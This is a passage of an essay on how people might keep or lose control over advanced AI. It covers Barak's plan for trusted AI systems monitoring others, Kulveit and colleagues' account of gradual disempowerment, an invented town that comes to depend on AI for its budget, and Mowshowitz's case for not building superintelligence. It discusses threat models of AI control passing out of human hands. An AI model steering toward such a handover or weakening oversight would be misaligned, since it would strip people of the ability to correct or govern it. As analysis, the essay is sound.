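Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, also rejected handing control to AI, an idea Dean Ball had called the industry's "silent consensus". Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to stay in charge with the help of AI. Trusted systems would monitor the others and stay ahead of them, so that no badly aligned system could become strong enough to endanger the world. He admits that this plan would fail on the present course and would need a limit on the rate of progress, which he does not know how to set.

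These denials matter because they commit well-placed people to an aim that others can hold them to. But the denials don't explain how voters would control a machine whose advice they could no longer judge. Amodei's distinction between doing tasks and governing is clear when AI works on a single drug, but less clear when it also drafts the budget, predicts the effects of each law and advises the minister who has to choose.

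### Control can pass without a decision

Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025 how people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture even if nobody wanted a handover. Songs, news and political ideas have always needed people to create and pass them on, so ideas that destroyed their followers tended to die out with them. If machines write most of what people read, keep them company and read each other's work, ideas can spread because they suit machines or hold people's attention, whether or not they benefit people.

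The three systems normally correct each other. Workers have used their votes to change the law when factories treated them badly, and newspapers have exposed corrupt governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this protection fails if people lose influence over all three together.

An invented town shows how this could happen without anyone choosing it. The council asks an AI to check its budget for errors. The AI does this well, so the next year the council has it write the first draft. Councillors change a few items, but the changes usually turn out badly, so they make fewer. When the town's accountants retire, the council does not replace them. After ten years the councillors still vote on the budget and can legally reject it, but nobody in the town could write another. Neighbouring towns that kept their accountants had higher taxes and lost businesses, so most have since handed the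 work to AI too.

An OpenAI employee who writes as roon made a similar observation about companies. He wrote that organisations, whatever their original purpose, come to spend their effort on speeding up the arrival of advanced AI and "giving more of oneself to it", because those that did so have succeeded. Teslo adds that some people in San Francisco would like an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

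Plan A has the same problem. By 2035 in its scenario, machines do 85% of the work and people depend on a dividend that the state can cut. Voters could no longer strike, and the state would need very few of them as workers or taxpayers. People are due to decide in 2040 whether to trust the machines with control, but by then they might be unable to refuse. The plan would be safer on this point if people kept some essential jobs, or owned a share of the machines instead of receiving a payment from the government.

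Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, taxing income from AI, keeping humans in charge of critical decisions, and giving each citizen an AI that represents his or her interests. The town could, for example, require its staff to write one budget in five without help. This would cost money and produce a worse budget, but the council would find out whether it could still do the work. Similarly, Apollo Research has asked for AI companies to report to the government how much of their development work they have automated.

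### Not building as the alternative

Mowshowitz concludes that the companies have no real plan for staying in control. Their leaders know that people do not want a handover to AI, so they talk about democratic control and hope that somebody, perhaps with the help of wiser machines, will work out the details. Apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he has seen is either worse than a handover or so unstable that it would turn into one.

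Mowshowitz is probably right about the instability. An arrangement in which people supervise machines far more capable than themselves would have to survive competition between companies, between countries and between the machines. But refusing to build is not stable either. Governments would have to keep enforcing the ban while chips and methods improved, and Plan A sets a date because of this difficulty. His claim is therefore best read as a comparison. Even if a ban fails after thirty years, people can still change course during those years, whereas a handover that goes wrong may be impossible to reverse.

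Even if no one built superintelligence, AI could still replace people by the slower route that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The AI in the invented town was good at budgets and did not need to be better than people at everything. Machines as good as the best human experts could take over most work and most official decisions without breaking a ban on superintelligence, so a country with a ban would still need rules to keep people necessary.
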